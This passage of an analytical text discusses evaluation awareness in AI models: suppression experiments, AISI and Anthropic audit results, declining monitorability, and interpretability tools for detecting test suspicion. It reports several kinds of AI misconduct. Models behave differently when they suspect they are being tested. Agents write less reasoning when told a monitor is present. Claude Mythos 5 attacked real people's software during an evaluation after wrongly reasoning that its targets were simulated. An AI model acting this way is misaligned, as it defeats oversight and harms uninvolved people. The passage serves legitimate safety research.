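Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to hugobowne's summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, suppression made the model cooperate more with misuse and harmful instructions but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with suppression, the model's misconduct stayed below that of the two previous models without it. Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar pattern.

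External tests had the same limitation. AISI reported that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but couldn't rule out that awareness of being tested had changed their behaviour. One response is to make tests harder to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company, and separately analysed whether the models could distinguish these scenarios from real use. A realistic test measures the behaviour directly, which avoids the uncertainty about what suppression does to a model.

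When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it concluded that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, and it reported only modest effects on behaviour so far. For Claude Mythos 5.2, in November, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge rated the evidence of test awareness from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more meant that the tools' readings linked the awareness to a particular choice the model had made. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts were rated 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

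cheema's complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a fair criticism. A model that suspects a test in every transcript and behaves identically in real use is safer than one that suspects a test in a tenth of them and misbehaves in the rest. Measuring how often a model is suspicious gives s in the formula at the start of this section, but an auditor also needs the difference between m₀ and m₁.

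In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published by AISI in December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make AI agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. A model can consider that possibility without believing it or acting on it, so the 96% doesn't conflict with Anthropic's 43%.

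When the model voices suspicion of a test in 96% of runs, excluding those runs is nearly useless. Only about 20 of 500 runs would remain, and even if the model behaved well in all 20, the true rate of misconduct could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. The model might also have suspected a test in some of those 20 runs without saying so.

Models may also become more likely to suspect a test without writing that down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any steps, while earlier models could manage only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recognising an artificial situation probably takes less reasoning than that. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the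 Art* (2026) argues that outside evaluators now need access to models' internals for this reason.

Suspecting a test doesn't always improve behaviour. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

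A model like this may use the belief that it is being tested as an excuse to misbehave, so suppressing that belief could reduce misconduct. An auditor who assumes that suspicion always makes a model look safer would then correct the results in the wrong direction. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even if the model thought it was in a simulation.

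### Reading suspicion as text

In the Sonnet 4.5 study, the researchers had to choose features and interpret their labels. An auditor who uses a natural-language autoencoder, the tool that helped agents find the hidden objective, can instead search written descriptions of activations for signs that the model suspects a test. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' terms, the autoencoder's verbalizer writes the descriptions and its reconstructor rebuilds the activations.

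A blog post on monkfrom.earth gives the results of one such search. The descriptions indicated that Claude was aware of being evaluated on 26% of problems from SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations on Anthropic's website. Claude's written reasoning rarely showed this awareness. The low rate in real conversations shows that the autoencoder doesn't produce descriptions of test awareness for every input. Real programming requests would be a better control, since most conversations look nothing like SWE-bench.

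Good reconstruction shows that a description retains a lot of information, but some of its statements can still be false. Suppose the verbalizer writes "quotes an official report" whenever a passage has a formal tone. The reconstructor can learn to treat these words as a sign of formality and rebuild the activation well, even if the passage quotes nothing. Training doesn't penalise the false statement as long as the reconstruction is good. This may be one reason the descriptions often get the general subject right but the details wrong.

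The part of the activations that the reconstructor doesn't recover also matters. In the invented loan model, a tiny share of each unit's variance was enough to change decisions. A suspicion of being tested that accounts for a similarly small share could be missing from a description that scores well on reconstruction. A description that mentions a test is therefore a reason to investigate, but one that doesn't is weak evidence that the model suspects nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and trained autoencoders for popular open models, so others can check the descriptions against behaviour they know.

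### Practical tasks and full reverse-engineering

In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, uses the Sonnet 4.5 study to argue that researchers should choose their work differently. Nanda says the field has concentrated too much on ambitious reverse-engineering, which aims at a nearly complete account of how a network computes its outputs. In Nanda's view, that approach contributed nothing to this study, while subtracting the activations for one short prompt from those for another worked.

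Nanda recommends starting with a goal that matters for safety, such as making a model believe that it isn't being tested. Researchers then choose a measurable task that stands in for the goal and use it to check whether their ideas help. They can still explore out of curiosity, but Nanda's team tries to stop after about two weeks and look for a task that would confirm what they have found. Nanda argues that researchers easily fool themselves without an objective test, and that even a true finding may be useless.

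Nanda cites the team's own research on SAEs as an example. For the first half of 2024, the team tried to improve SAEs' scores for reconstructing a model in interpretable terms, and Nanda says it learned little. It made more progress when it tried using SAEs for particular tasks. Much like Peng and colleagues, the team concluded that SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but that simpler methods were better at detecting or changing a known concept.

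The Sonnet 4.5 study supports Nanda's general point better than it supports the details. Researchers used SAE features, not paired prompts, to find that the model's response to artificial content had grown. One of those features was also among the two most effective directions in the longer conversations, so paired prompts weren't clearly better even for changing a known concept. SAEs are far from giving a complete account of a network, but these results didn't require one.

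Nanda's stand-in task is also hard to score. If a model stops mentioning tests after suppression, it may have stopped suspecting them or only stopped saying so. Anthropic similarly suggests that some features may affect what the model says about tests, while others affect what it recognises internally. Telling these possibilities apart requires some knowledge of what happens between the prompt and the answer.

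Steering showed that certain directions affect behaviour, but Anthropic's researchers say they don't understand the mechanism, and they suggest tracing it through the network's circuits. The need to explain this mechanism is the best argument for continuing with fuller reverse-engineering. If suspecting a test leads the model to apply its principles, there should be a path from features for artificial content to features for ethics. If suppressing those directions merely weakens the model's reasoning, there should be no such path, and engineers would need a different repair.

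A more ambitious hope is that a complete account of a model could prove it free of deception. Nanda thinks this goal has narrowed the field too much, and current tools are far from achieving it. A proof about an SAE's reconstruction of a model wouldn't cover what the reconstruction leaves out, and in the GPT-4 test that Sharkey and colleagues cite, it left out a lot. Tracing one behaviour at a time is more modest, and it fits Nanda's approach if someone checks the resulting explanation on a task.

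A model could also behave better in tests than in real use without suspecting a test. If training improved its behaviour only in situations like the training examples, the model could pass tests that resemble those examples and still behave worse elsewhere. Suppressing suspicion wouldn't expose that gap, because the tests would still resemble the training examples. Auditors would need to identify which properties of a situation trigger the good behaviour and test the model in situations that lack them.
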